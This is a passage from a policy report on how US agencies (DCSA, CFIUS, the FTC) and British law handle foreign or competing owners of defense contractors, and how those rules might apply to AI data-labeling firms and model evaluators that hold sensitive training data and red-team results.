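|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | 400 | $109.4 |
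| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | 412 | $103.7 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | 394 | $102.8 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | 403 | $139.0 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | 479 | $163.2 |

DCSA conducted few reviews in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic, and monitored many companies remotely instead. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of reviews rose by 30 percent, although the field staff didn't grow. DCSA may have become more efficient or its reviews may have become shorter, but the totals don't show which. Staffing rose by 19 percent in 2025, but more than half of the new people went to headquarters, partly to prepare for vetting companies without classified contracts.

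In June 2023 DCSA's director told the Pentagon that the agency had the resources to carry out required oversight of only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. A separate DCSA assessment that month put its coverage at 40 percent. Policy called for reviews at 9,611 facilities in fiscal 2023, and DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, or about 38 percent.

The director offered three options for expansion and recommended the largest, which would have added 436 people. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of them, and its officials were considering longer intervals between reviews and a larger role for the military services. In April 2026 the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to draw up a plan for dealing with the shortage.

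Foreign-owned contractors probably get more attention than these totals suggest. Policy calls for a review every 12 months at a contractor with an agreement, compared with every 18 months at many others. DCSA's guidance for 2024 listed foreign-influenced facilities that had gone more than 18 months without a review among its main risks, so it evidently doesn't always meet that target. To let regional staff concentrate on harder cases, DCSA has moved about 5,000 lower-risk facilities, none under foreign influence, to a central office. That office had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff in June 2025, and all 12 focus groups criticized it.

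Long gaps between reviews appear to lead to more weaknesses. DCSA officials told GAO that they had found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for each year a review was delayed. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the facilities that waited longest may have differed in other ways, but it fits what staff described in the focus groups. One recalled asking a five-person company about its insider threat program and hearing, "Well, we look at each other and that's it."

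### Known breaches and unknown leaks

DCSA documented 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. A violation is any failure to follow security rules if it could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, so the figure isn't a count of leaks. Most were "data spills", in which classified material ends up on an unclassified computer system, and contractors reported most violations themselves. GAO doesn't say how many occurred at foreign-owned companies, so the total doesn't measure how well these agreements work.

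The clearest breach connected with a foreign owner in these audits dates from the early 1990s. At one of the 14 firms in GAO's 1996 report, a foreigner employed by the parent helped with a B-2 bomber computer system. This employee could see export-controlled information, although the American company hadn't obtained the legally required license. The information was sensitive but apparently not classified. GAO didn't say whether the parent used it.

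The same report describes a company whose home country's intelligence service had recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms in the late 1980s. The agents were apparently stealing technical information for the company. The company also owned an American contractor that did Top Secret work under a proxy agreement. GAO reported no theft through that contractor, but the case shows that the government sometimes relied on a proxy agreement to restrain an owner that had apparently benefited from espionage against other American firms.

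Calculating how many leaks an agreement prevents requires knowing how many would have happened without it and how many happened anyway. No one can observe the first number, because the same contractor can't operate both with and without an agreement. The second can be only partly observed, because an engineer can, for example, read out a design over the telephone without moving the file, and neither side has any reason to report the call.

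The absence of known leaks is weak evidence that few occurred. Suppose that each of the 20 contractors with special security agreements in 1989 had the same probability *p* of leaking, and that officials would detect a share *d* of all leaks. The probability that officials would know of no leak at any of the 20 is (1 − *pd*)²⁰, which remains above 5 percent as long as *pd* is less than about 0.14. Even if officials detected every leak, knowing of none would be compatible with a leak probability of about one in seven for each contractor. If they detected a quarter of leaks, it would be compatible with a probability of more than half. The calculation doesn't suggest that so many leaks occurred, only that the officials' statement in 1990 couldn't rule it out.

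Evidence about procedures also doesn't reliably show whether secrets leaked. An unreported visit may have involved a leak or only a routine conversation about spare parts, and a company with perfect records can still lose secrets by telephone. Counts of violations are ambiguous too, because they rise both when security gets worse and when inspectors look harder. These audits do show that some of the barriers were weaker in practice than on paper. That is a good reason to expect more leaks than the agreements' wording would suggest, but it doesn't give a rate.

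Better evidence seems possible. DCSA could compare violations at contractors under each type of agreement with those at American-owned contractors of similar size that do similar work. It could also arrange for employees of a foreign parent to request protected files and count how often they get the files. This test would directly measure whether people refuse requests that the agreement requires them to refuse, but it would miss leaks started by a contractor's own staff.

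DCSA has had a harder time arguing for more staff because it has no measure of its results. Its 2023 request relied on projections of how many violations and weaknesses more inspectors would find. Pentagon officials told GAO they hadn't acted on the request partly because the data were insufficient. Officials at DCSA's central office for lower-risk facilities said they could count the alerts they issued but had trouble measuring what those alerts achieved.

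## The proposed extension to unclassified defense contracts

Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, the annual defense policy law, extends FOCI review to companies whose Pentagon contracts involve no classified information. On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule to implement it, which could cover AI suppliers that have never needed a clearance. DCSA, which already lacks the staff to inspect all the contractors it supervises, may soon have to check the owners of many more.

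### Six years from law to proposal

Section 847 became law in December 2019. Its text, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Modernization of acquisition processes to ensure integrity of industrial base*, requires contractors to tell DCSA who their beneficial owners are and whether they are under FOCI. The act borrows its definition of a beneficial owner from a securities regulation, which counts any person or company that has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, whatever name is on the register. If Meta did hand its votes in Scale AI to Alexandr Wang, both would probably be beneficial owners, Wang because he votes the shares and Meta because it can presumably sell them.

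Section 819 of the next year's act, reproduced in Wifcon's *Modifications to Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, required the department to produce a plan by March 1, 2021, and revised regulations by July 1. It also required periodic examinations of whether contractors were complying. The department missed the March deadline and produced no plan, according to *Time for Pentagon to Implement the Law*, a fact sheet by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The department issued internal procedures, Instruction 5205.87, in May 2024. The proposed rule came almost five years after the deadline for the regulations.

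The department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Comments closed on July 6, and in mid-July the docket record for the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) showed 37 comments and no effective date. Uncleared contractors don't have to make these disclosures until the department finishes the rule, and the details could still change.

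### From the bid to a change of owner

The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) covers any company that holds or bids for a Defense Department contract or subcontract above $5 million, at any level of the supply chain. A bidder fills in the SF 328, as cleared contractors do, and files it, along with its beneficial owners' contact details, in the National Industrial Security System (NISS), DCSA's database. By making an offer, the bidder vouches that the information is current, accurate and complete.

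Under Instruction 5205.87, the Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), the buying agency tells DCSA which bidders it is still considering. DCSA then has 25 working days to report any signs of foreign influence and propose a way to deal with them. It can reuse a review from the past 12 months if the owners haven't changed. If an official of the buying agency concludes that no measure could reduce the risk enough, the agency cannot award the contract.

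DCSA has less authority over unclassified contracts than over classified work. It grants or refuses facility clearances itself, but under section 847 it only supplies information for someone else's decision, as DCSA's *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* explains. Yet a contracting officer could not award, modify or extend a contract above $5 million unless NISS listed the company as "eligible", and the proposal leaves unclear who would assign that status. Eligibility can't depend on finished protections, because a company has 90 days after the award to put them in place, so some eligible companies would only have promised them.

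The deadlines continue after the award.

| Event | What the contractor must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA finds a risk that mitigation can reduce before the award | Agree to the measures | At the award |
| The company wins the contract | Put the measures in place | 90 calendar days |
| The owners change | File an updated SF 328 | No number of days given |
| The contractor concludes that a change may put it or a subcontractor under FOCI | Report the owner's name and other relevant information | 3 business days |
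| DCSA notifies the contractor of a risk | Start a plan and confirm that it will follow DCSA's recommendations | 10 business days |
| Someone identifies a risk during the contract | Put the measures in place | 90 calendar days |

Cleared contractors must report talks that could lead to foreign control, but the proposed clause covers only changes that have already happened, so the new owner may be in charge before the government learns of the sale. If DCSA took its full 25 working days to review the change, and the contractor used all the time allowed for reporting and mitigation, more than four months would pass before protection was in place. Neither the clause nor the instruction requires interim measures. The gap could well be longer, since agreements with cleared companies have taken more than 90 days on average.

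The instruction also doesn't specify how large a change of ownership must be before a contractor has to report it, though LexBlog points to the existing 5 percent threshold as a guide. Dechert's *The Pentagon Enters Its Mitigation Era* (2026) advises contractors and investors to examine ownership and possible mitigation well before a bid or a deal. Careful buyers may do this, which would partly make up for the lack of a requirement to give early notice.

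### Mitigation without a clearance

The proposed rule doesn't specify what an uncleared company under FOCI must do. The contractor must accept whatever measures the government enters in NISS, and under the instruction, DCSA chooses them case by case. The department's cost estimate omits the cost of mitigation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects "a FOCI-like regulatory regime" for uncleared contractors, which suggests that DCSA will adapt the agreements it already uses.

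Those agreements would need a lot of adapting. The outside directors and company officers who serve on their security committees hold clearances, but an uncleared company may have no officers who do. Employees can also use the markings on classified documents to see what to withhold from the parent company, while a folder of training labels may have no markings.

The government would have less leverage as well. It can't suspend a clearance that a company doesn't have, so its main threat would be to withhold the contract or refuse to extend it. That would worry a company that depends on defense work, but a labeling firm that earns most of its revenue from private AI developers might prefer to give up the contract.

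The protection would also be temporary. Under the instruction, DCSA ends the mitigation once it learns that all the company's covered contracts are complete or terminated. The supplier may still hold copies of the data then, and its foreign owner would face no restriction under this program. The contract would therefore have to require the supplier to delete the data.

### The exemption for commercial work

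Section 847 exempts commercial products and services, roughly the kinds that private customers also buy. According to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), a designated official may lift the exemption for a contract that poses a risk to national security, or a risk of compromise, because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes".

The proposed rule uses "designated senior DoD official" as a placeholder, so it is not yet known who that official will be. Under Instruction 5205.87, the heads of the department's components, such as the Army and Navy, decide whether to lift the exemption, or designate officials to decide. If the final rule follows the instruction, the Army might lift the exemption for a service while the Navy keeps it.

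The proposed rule doesn't define sensitive data, systems or processes. The instruction gives examples, including personally identifiable information, cybersecurity, national security systems and controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it isn't secret. Training data and AI models could fit some of these categories, but the instruction doesn't name them.

The exemption for commercial contracts seems inconsistent with the department's own reasoning. To justify covering some of these contracts, the department argues that the risk comes from who owns a company, "not necessarily what is being procured". That seems right, and a hostile owner can learn as much from a commercial contract as from a custom one. But applying the rule to every commercial purchase would probably drive away some companies with plenty of other customers, including AI companies the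 Pentagon wants to buy from.

### Two AI suppliers

A firm might label objects in unclassified drone footage for the Pentagon under a $6 million subcontract, which is above the threshold. But private companies also buy image labeling, so the work may count as a commercial service. The firm would then not have to disclose anything unless an official lifted the exemption for commercial services. The official would have good reason to lift it, because the footage and labels reveal what the military wants its systems to recognize.

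Without the exemption, the larger contractor couldn't award the subcontract until the firm was eligible. If a foreign company bought the firm halfway through the work, the firm would have to report its new owner, and DCSA might recommend that it keep the footage on servers the parent couldn't reach. That would protect the Pentagon's footage but not necessarily the prompts and grading rubrics the firm held for private AI developers. Those developers would benefit only from measures that applied to the whole company, such as independent directors.

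The larger contractor could also avoid the rule by splitting the job into two $3 million subcontracts, if the threshold applies to each one separately. The wording suggests it does, and defense contractors have asked the department to confirm this.

If a US company bought the firm, the firm would still have to report a new beneficial owner. The clause also allows mitigation where beneficial ownership itself endangers national security. That might cover an American owner with worrying connections, but not an AI developer that only wanted to see its rivals' orders. DCSA describes section 847 as aimed partly at conflicts of interest, but the proposed clause doesn't address commercial ones.

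The rule wouldn't apply to an evaluator that tests models for private developers and has no part in a Pentagon contract. A foreign state could buy the evaluator, along with its records of how several models' safeguards fail, without triggering a review under section 847. The rule might cover the evaluator if a developer with a defense contract paid it more than $5 million for testing as part of that contract. But testing that the developer buys for a model it sells to everyone probably wouldn't count as a subcontract.

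A price threshold does not reliably identify which AI suppliers hold sensitive data. Transluce, for example, receives no fee for its work inside OpenAI, but its staff can read the reasoning of an unreleased model.

### How many companies the rule would cover

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. According to procurement data, an average of 3,774 companies a year had awards above $5 million in fiscal 2022 through 2024, not counting awards made entirely under commercial procedures. The department then assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each company (3,774 × 2 × 5 = 37,740).

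The result estimates only the bidders' subcontractors, because the multiplication leaves out the bidders themselves. The same assumptions give quite different totals depending on who is counted.

| Companies counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The department's figure | 3,774 × 2 × 5 | 37,740 |
| All bidders and all their subcontractors | 7,548 + 37,740 | 45,288 |
| All bidders, but only the winners' subcontractors | 7,548 + 18,870 | 26,418 |
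| All bidders, with one covered subcontractor each | 7,548 + 7,548 | 15,096 |

The assumption of five subcontractors is probably much too high. A subcontract counts only if it is worth more than $5 million, and a company with a $6 million contract can't award five of those. The method also counts a company again each time it bids or works for another contractor. Another assumption lowers the estimate. The department assumed that no official would ever lift the commercial exemption, because it couldn't predict how often that would happen. The true number could be well below 37,740, but nobody can calculate it from the published data.

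Even so, the increase would be large. The official estimate of companies covered is about three times the number of cleared facilities DCSA supervises, which is a little over 12,500, although some companies would appear in both groups and one company can have several facilities. Reviewing ownership documents takes less work than inspecting a site, so the number of reviews is a better measure of the burden. DLA Piper reports that DCSA has handled roughly 2,000 FOCI cases a year and is preparing for more than 40,000. That would be an increase from about eight cases per working day to about 160.

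Some of those cases would lead to agreements that DCSA has to supervise. In 2014, about 2.6 percent of cleared companies had such an agreement. If the share were the same among 37,740 uncleared companies, DCSA would have almost 1,000 more agreements to check every year. Foreign ownership may well be more common among companies that have never needed a clearance.

DCSA says on its section 847 page that it has the resources it needs. This is hard to reconcile with its director's warning in 2023 that it couldn't properly oversee most of cleared industry. DCSA has since added staff, but it hasn't yet shown that it can do 20 times as many reviews.

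### The dispute over delay, deadlines and subcontractors

The department's main argument for the rule is that the government can't manage foreign influence it doesn't know about. The department describes ownership of uncleared contractors as a gap that foreign adversaries have exploited to obtain sensitive data, intellectual property and critical technologies. The proposal gives no examples or count of such cases, so readers can't judge how common they are. But the sale of Figure Eight to an Australian company showed that the gap exists.

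CODSIA (2026), a council of eight defense, technology and construction associations, accepted this aim in comments dated July 6 but asked for 13 changes. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but several of their practical points are convincing.

The associations worry most about delay. If DCSA falls behind, an agency might be unable to extend a contract with a company that is performing well and has no known foreign ties. Government auditors have found NISS slow and often out of service, and its replacement isn't finished. CODSIA wants agencies to be allowed to proceed when a company has filed complete information and DCSA has found no risk that can't be mitigated. It also suggests a 30-day grace period for new awards and a trial run before the rule applies broadly.

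Letting contracts go ahead before the ownership review is finished would shift the risk of a slow review from the contractor to the government, which might share sensitive data with a company whose owners nobody had checked. That risk seems reasonable for a routine extension with no reported change of ownership. It is much harder to justify for a new contractor, or for one that a foreign company has just bought, because the buyer could copy the data during the delay.

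CODSIA also considers the 10-day and 90-day deadlines unrealistic where a company must renegotiate investors' rights or separate its data from its parent's. It wants DCSA to set a schedule for each case. DCSA's record supports the complaint, but flexible schedules have let interim arrangements run far past their intended end. A fixed deadline for cutting off the owner's access to data, with more time for changes to the board, would deal with both problems.

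The paperwork estimate looks too low. The department expects a bidder to need about 10 minutes to confirm that its filing is correct, and puts the total cost at $168,534 a year, or about $22 for each of 7,548 bidders. CODSIA replies that companies with private equity investors or complicated parent companies will need lawyers to trace their owners. Shares in a public company change hands daily, and CODSIA also wants the department to state that scattered, passive foreign shareholdings aren't an unacceptable risk by themselves.

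Some objections concern competition. CODSIA fears that officials will treat any foreign investment as a reason to choose an American-owned bidder, and the law firm Pillsbury warns that the process could be used to eliminate competitors before an award. Ownership filings are also commercially sensitive. CODSIA's member associations say agencies have sometimes demanded the SF 328 directly from bidders. The associations want only DCSA to receive the form.

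The hardest disagreement is over subcontractors. The proposed clause would make a contractor ensure that every subcontractor above $5 million is eligible and stays eligible. But the contractor can't see a subcontractor's filings in NISS, make the subcontractor's investors give up their rights, or speed up DCSA's review. CODSIA proposes letting a contractor rely in good faith on what its subcontractors tell it, unless the contractor actually knows the information is wrong.

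This is fair when a subcontractor conceals foreign ownership, since DCSA is better placed to discover it. But a contractor that relied only on its subcontractor's word might keep sending files after the subcontractor is sold. If NISS automatically notified contractors when a subcontractor lost its eligible status, they could stop sending files without investigating its shareholders.

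## Conditions placed on foreign purchases of companies with no secret contracts

An AI supplier that has never worked for the government can face a federal review when a foreign company buys it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business, including an evaluator that tests models only for private developers. It has less power over smaller stakes, and it is unclear how far that power extends to AI suppliers.

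### Which purchases CFIUS can review

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) covers purchases that could lead to foreign control and some investments that don't. It covers a noncontrolling investment only if the company is involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain certain access to the company's information, certain rights in the company, or a part in its important decisions. A foreign fund with a seat on a labeling firm's board would probably meet this second condition, but a shareholder who only collects dividends would not.

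If an investor buys a passive stake and later gets a board seat, the change in rights can count as a new transaction subject to review. The rule also covers deals designed to evade it. A loan that converts into shares usually counts only once the investor converts it, but sometimes counts from the start.

Some commenters said the rule sets the threshold for control too low, but the Treasury Department did not change it. If Meta had been foreign, CFIUS could probably have reviewed its purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI, especially if the deal gave a Meta executive the deciding votes. Appen's takeover of Figure Eight was a simpler case because the Australian buyer acquired the whole company.

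These rules fit nonprofits less well, because CFIUS probably could not treat a foreign donor's grant as a transaction, no matter how much influence the grant gave the donor.

### Whether weights and safety data count

The law doesn't clearly settle whether model weights or safety data are critical technology. The category depends largely on US export controls, so weights are most likely to qualify if exporting them would require a license. Red-team results are harder to classify. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous might contain controlled technical information, but a list of prompts that make it swear would not.

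An evaluator might fall under the rule even if it holds no model weights. The Treasury Department includes companies that "test" critical technology in its description of a critical-technology business. If an unreleased model counts as critical technology, a company that tests it is arguably such a business. That is a natural reading of "test", although the drafters may well have been thinking of laboratories that test hardware.

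Labeling firms are more likely to fall within the rule through the sensitive personal data they hold. They may have medical records they are annotating, or identity documents for thousands of workers. A grading rubric contains no personal data, though a rival developer might want it more than anything else the firm has. But once an investment falls within the rule for any reason, CFIUS can consider every national security risk it creates, including what the investor could learn from the rubrics.

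These categories don't limit CFIUS in a full takeover, where it has to decide only whether the deal endangers national security. Some of its stated concerns fit AI suppliers quite well. Its annual report for 2025 lists companies with data about businesses important to national security, and companies in sensitive fields with few alternative suppliers. CFIUS also considers US technological leadership. A Chinese AI developer that tried to buy an American evaluator would raise all three concerns.

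### When a buyer has to file

Most filings are voluntary, but a buyer may have to file if a foreign government holds a substantial interest in it. The parties must also declare some deals involving critical technology 30 days before closing. The 2020 rule identified these deals partly by industry codes, which the Treasury Department later replaced with a test based on export licensing. The uncertainty about weights therefore makes it unclear whether some buyers must file at all.

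Buyers often file anyway because clearance usually protects a deal from later review. If they don't file, CFIUS can review the deal at any time, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) explains. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of unreported deals. It investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A small AI supplier with no government customers could easily escape notice.

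A CFIUS review is faster than one by DCSA. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a short declaration. It has 45 days to review a full notice, plus another 45 if it opens an investigation. If it refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide. But lapses in government funding paused these deadlines for a total of more than 120 days in 2025.

A contractor's clients may learn nothing from a CFIUS review, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. By contrast, a defense subcontractor negotiating with a foreign buyer must tell the company that hired it about the talks.

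### What CFIUS can demand

If a deal creates a risk that other laws don't adequately address, CFIUS can negotiate an agreement or impose conditions. CFIUS says it must first conclude that the conditions will resolve the risk and that it can verify and enforce them. If it thinks no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who can block it or order the buyer to sell.

CFIUS tailors each agreement to the deal and often borrows from the defense agreements, including proxy arrangements and voting trusts. If a French company bought a firm that red-teams unreleased American models, CFIUS could require the firm to:

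- keep attack transcripts on servers in the United States and tell the government before moving them
- separate its networks from its parent's and restrict communications between the two
- set up a security committee and appoint a security officer and a director whom the government approves
- admit an outside monitor and pay for independent audits
- get approval before the parent increases its stake or gains new rights

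The outside monitor is a useful addition because it has less reason to protect the company than the internal committees that report under the defense agreements, although the company may be paying the monitor. CFIUS requires some companies to prevent or disclose monitors' conflicts of interest.

CFIUS cleared about 14 percent of notices with conditions in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). Since February 2025, the White House has also aimed to stop using open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries. Time limits on agreements would suit attack transcripts, which become outdated quickly, better than model weights.

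### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, having ended 23 during the year. It made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements. During a visit, officials interview managers and staff, inspect records and test who can get into buildings and systems. A visit is a much better check than reading a company's annual report, but most companies probably were not visited in 2025.

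The latest audit of this monitoring appears to be GAO (2024), which covered five of the agencies involved. Active agreements had risen from about five in 2000 to nearly 230 in 2022. The agencies had no documented process for agreeing on enforcement or for deciding when to end an outdated agreement, according to a summary by WTTL, a trade newsletter. The Treasury Department accepted GAO's recommendations and planned to double its monitoring staff. But MLex (2026) reported in September that site inspections had fallen and that companies were now being told to ask if they wanted an agreement changed or ended.

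The largest penalty CFIUS had announced by the end of 2024 was $60 million, against the phone company T-Mobile, for violating its agreement. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and had been slow to report it. CFIUS imposed five penalties totaling $87.75 million in 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Four were for breaking agreements and one was for misstatements to CFIUS.

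A $60 million penalty could destroy a small evaluator, so the threat of one should make its managers careful. The penalty would matter much less to a large foreign parent, and not at all to a state that wanted a leading model's weights.

### Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems

In February 2026, the government sued for the first time to enforce a presidential order to sell a company. The case concerns Jupiter Systems, a California company whose hardware and software display many video feeds on a wall of screens. Its customers include US defense and intelligence agencies. Suirui, a Chinese technology company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS.

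| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Suirui buys Jupiter |
| 2024 | CFIUS requests a filing |
| July 8, 2025 | President Trump orders Suirui to sell within 120 days and to stop looking at certain non-public information at once |
| February 3, 2026 | The deadline passes after two extensions |
| February 9, 2026 | The Justice Department sues |
| May 26, 2026 | A federal court puts Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court |

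Suirui argued that the government couldn't call the danger urgent after waiting for years, and that nobody had shown Suirui had done anything harmful. It said the sale was slow because it needed Chinese government approval. The court found that the risk came from Suirui's control of Jupiter, whether or not Suirui had misused it. According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the court also rejected closer monitoring as a substitute for a receiver because Suirui would still be in charge.

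The Jupiter case is a strong precedent for acting before anyone proves a leak. But Suirui controlled Jupiter for more than five years before the court intervened, and the order to stop looking at non-public information could not protect anything Suirui had already seen.

Enforcement can also ruin the company it is meant to protect. In June the receiver expected Jupiter to run out of cash by mid-July. Suirui has appealed, and in August The Wire China (2026) described the dispute as unresolved and Jupiter as close to bankruptcy. If an evaluator failed this way, its clients would lose the service and have to find out who controlled their files.

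### TikTok

The largest attempt to wall off a data company from a foreign owner involved TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users and a Chinese parent, ByteDance. In August 2020 CFIUS concluded that TikTok couldn't reduce the risk enough, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind its US business. TikTok challenged the order in court and then negotiated with the Biden administration over an alternative. In a later court petition, TikTok (2024) said it had spent more than $2 billion on protections and that the draft agreement was 90 pages long.

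The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court that later heard TikTok's case, describes the final offer, from August 2022. A separate subsidiary would protect American users' data and oversee the app in the United States, and the government would approve the subsidiary's key managers. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the source code, including the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The government could order a temporary shutdown in certain circumstances, such as when TikTok used code that nobody had reviewed.

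The offer divided users' data into three classes. ByteDance could see protected data, such as passwords and names, only under special procedures. It could freely receive anything users had made public. It could also receive "excepted" data, which included certain agreed fields and encrypted phone numbers and email addresses.

Officials rejected the offer mainly because some data would still go to China and ByteDance's executives could still direct the American business. The officials expected the subsidiary's staff to give in to pressure from the parent and doubted that the government could detect violations. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would keep writing the code, which ran to an estimated two billion lines. Oracle thought reviewing it would take three years, according to a Justice Department statement cited by Senator Edward Markey (2026).

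TikTok replied that it would anonymize data and that Oracle could speed up the review with standard methods. It also regarded the shutdown power as unprecedented. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but the court deferred to the officials' judgment that the agreement would have required them to trust ByteDance. The officials' point about monitoring is convincing, because an agreement can't deter violations that nobody can see.

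In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The law also required the sale to end any operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. The sale closed in January 2026, after President Trump had repeatedly postponed enforcement.

| | Offer of August 2022 | Joint venture since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's share | All of it | 19.9 percent |
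| Who oversees the protected business | A subsidiary whose key managers the government approves | A seven-member board with an American majority, including TikTok's chief executive |
| The algorithm | ByteDance writes it and Oracle inspects it | The venture licenses it from ByteDance and retrains it on American data |
| Who checks compliance | Oracle | Oracle, which now owns 15 percent and has a director |
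| Government power to shut the app down | In certain circumstances | None announced |

The investment firms Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi-based MGX each own 15 percent of the TikTok joint venture, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third. Fortune (2026) notes that the safeguards largely follow TikTok's earlier plan and that the main difference is who owns the company.

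ByteDance's stake is just below the 20 percent at which the 2024 law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Markey argues that the license for the algorithm is the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to end. In May 2026 he asked the venture whether ByteDance still maintains the code and what data goes back to ByteDance. The White House seems satisfied. In August it lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices because of the new ownership, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026).

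Markey's objection seems right on the wording of the law. Oracle's double role as auditor and part-owner is also a weakness, because Oracle would lose money if it reported a serious problem.

A newly bought AI evaluator should be easier to separate from its foreign owner than TikTok was, because it would still have its own staff, software and servers on the day of the sale, and CFIUS could require it to keep them. But the power to shut it down would protect its clients less than it would protect TikTok's users. A shutdown would stop any manipulation of those users, but an evaluator's owner would still have any transcripts it had already copied.

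### The British alternative

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 uses a list of sectors to decide some questions that US law leaves to export controls. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Regulations define which AI work counts, so the requirement may not cover some labeling firms and evaluators. A notifiable purchase completed without approval is legally void, which gives buyers a much stronger reason to file than the risk of a later review.

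The act also applies to British buyers, so the government could examine a purchase like Meta's stake in Scale even if both companies were British. It could intervene only on national security grounds, not because the buyer competed with the supplier's clients.

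## Rules for domestic owners with a competing interest

Foreign-investment review can't help an AI developer when an American rival buys its supplier, but other US rules address owners with a competing interest. Antitrust agencies sometimes order a merged company to keep clients' secrets from the division that competes with those clients. Procurement officials can reject a contractor that would have to judge its own affiliate, and securities rules restrict who may own an auditor. These rules mostly don't apply to AI suppliers, but agencies have decades of experience with them.

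### The barrier inside Northrop Grumman

In September 2017 Northrop Grumman, one of four companies able to supply missile systems to the US government, agreed to buy Orbital ATK for about $7.8 billion. Orbital was one of only two viable suppliers of solid rocket motors for those missiles. A company bidding to build a missile has to share confidential information with its motor supplier, according to the FTC's *Northrop Grumman Corporation and Orbital ATK, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2018). After the sale, Northrop's competitors would be giving that information to a part of Northrop. AI developers are in much the same position when a rival buys the firm that labels their data or tests their models.

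Information could also leak in the other direction if Northrop's missile designers bought motors from Orbital's competitor and passed what they learned to Orbital's engineers.

The FTC allowed the purchase in June 2018 under a 20-year order, which it put into force before taking public comments because a missile competition was already under way. The order requires Northrop to:

- assign a separate team to each competing missile builder that wants its motors
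- keep those teams apart from the staff who work on Northrop's own missile bid
- stop its missile business from passing other motor makers' secrets to its motor business
- offer motors to its competitors on non-discriminatory terms whenever it is bidding too

The first requirement would suit an AI supplier well, because it protects clients from each other as well as from the owner. The last requirement covers matters such as price, schedule, quality, staff and technology. Without it, Northrop could have kept every secret and still delivered late to its rivals and assigned them its weakest engineers. A labeling firm could similarly keep a client's grading rubrics confidential but reserve its best annotators for its owner.

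The Defense Department, which buys the missiles, appoints a compliance officer to oversee this. The officer can interview Northrop's staff, inspect its sites, demand documents and hire outside advisers at Northrop's expense. The Department of Defense's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024) named the officer and gave contact details for questions. This arrangement is stronger than Scale AI's promises to its clients, which named no outside monitor. But it depends on a single large customer that deals with all the competitors and wants each treated fairly, and AI suppliers lack such a customer.

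The barrier allows a Management Oversight Group at Northrop to see some of a competitor's confidential information, but not the competitor's overall bid price or strategy, or anything unrelated to motors. Northrop's chief legal officer must first check that the disclosure is allowed, and the compliance officer can review it. The group may not use the information to help Northrop's own bid.

Boeing, which also built missiles, thought the safeguards were too loose. It wanted the FTC to keep members of the group from influencing Northrop's bid at all, and to have the compliance officer see any confidential information before the group did. It also wanted the officer to approve motor fees and review Northrop's missile proposals in advance. The FTC refused each request in its replies to commenters, *Northrop Grumman Corporation and Orbital ATK, Inc* (2018). It argued that the existing safeguards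 should prevent misuse and that reviewing every proposal could delay weapons or make them more expensive.

Boeing was right about the group, because a manager who has read a competitor's technical plans can't forget them when a decision about Northrop's own missile comes up. The first person to check the disclosure also works for Northrop. The FTC's concern about delay is more convincing for proposals and fees, because an overseer can examine those afterward.

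#### What is known of compliance

In July 2019 Boeing dropped out of the competition to build the next US intercontinental ballistic missile. A spokesman later said this was partly because of concern about whether Northrop was complying with the FTC's order, according to Inside Defense's *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC opened an investigation that October. In July 2022 Northrop's chief executive said the company was complying, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022). Politico reported the same year that the FTC had considered legal action.

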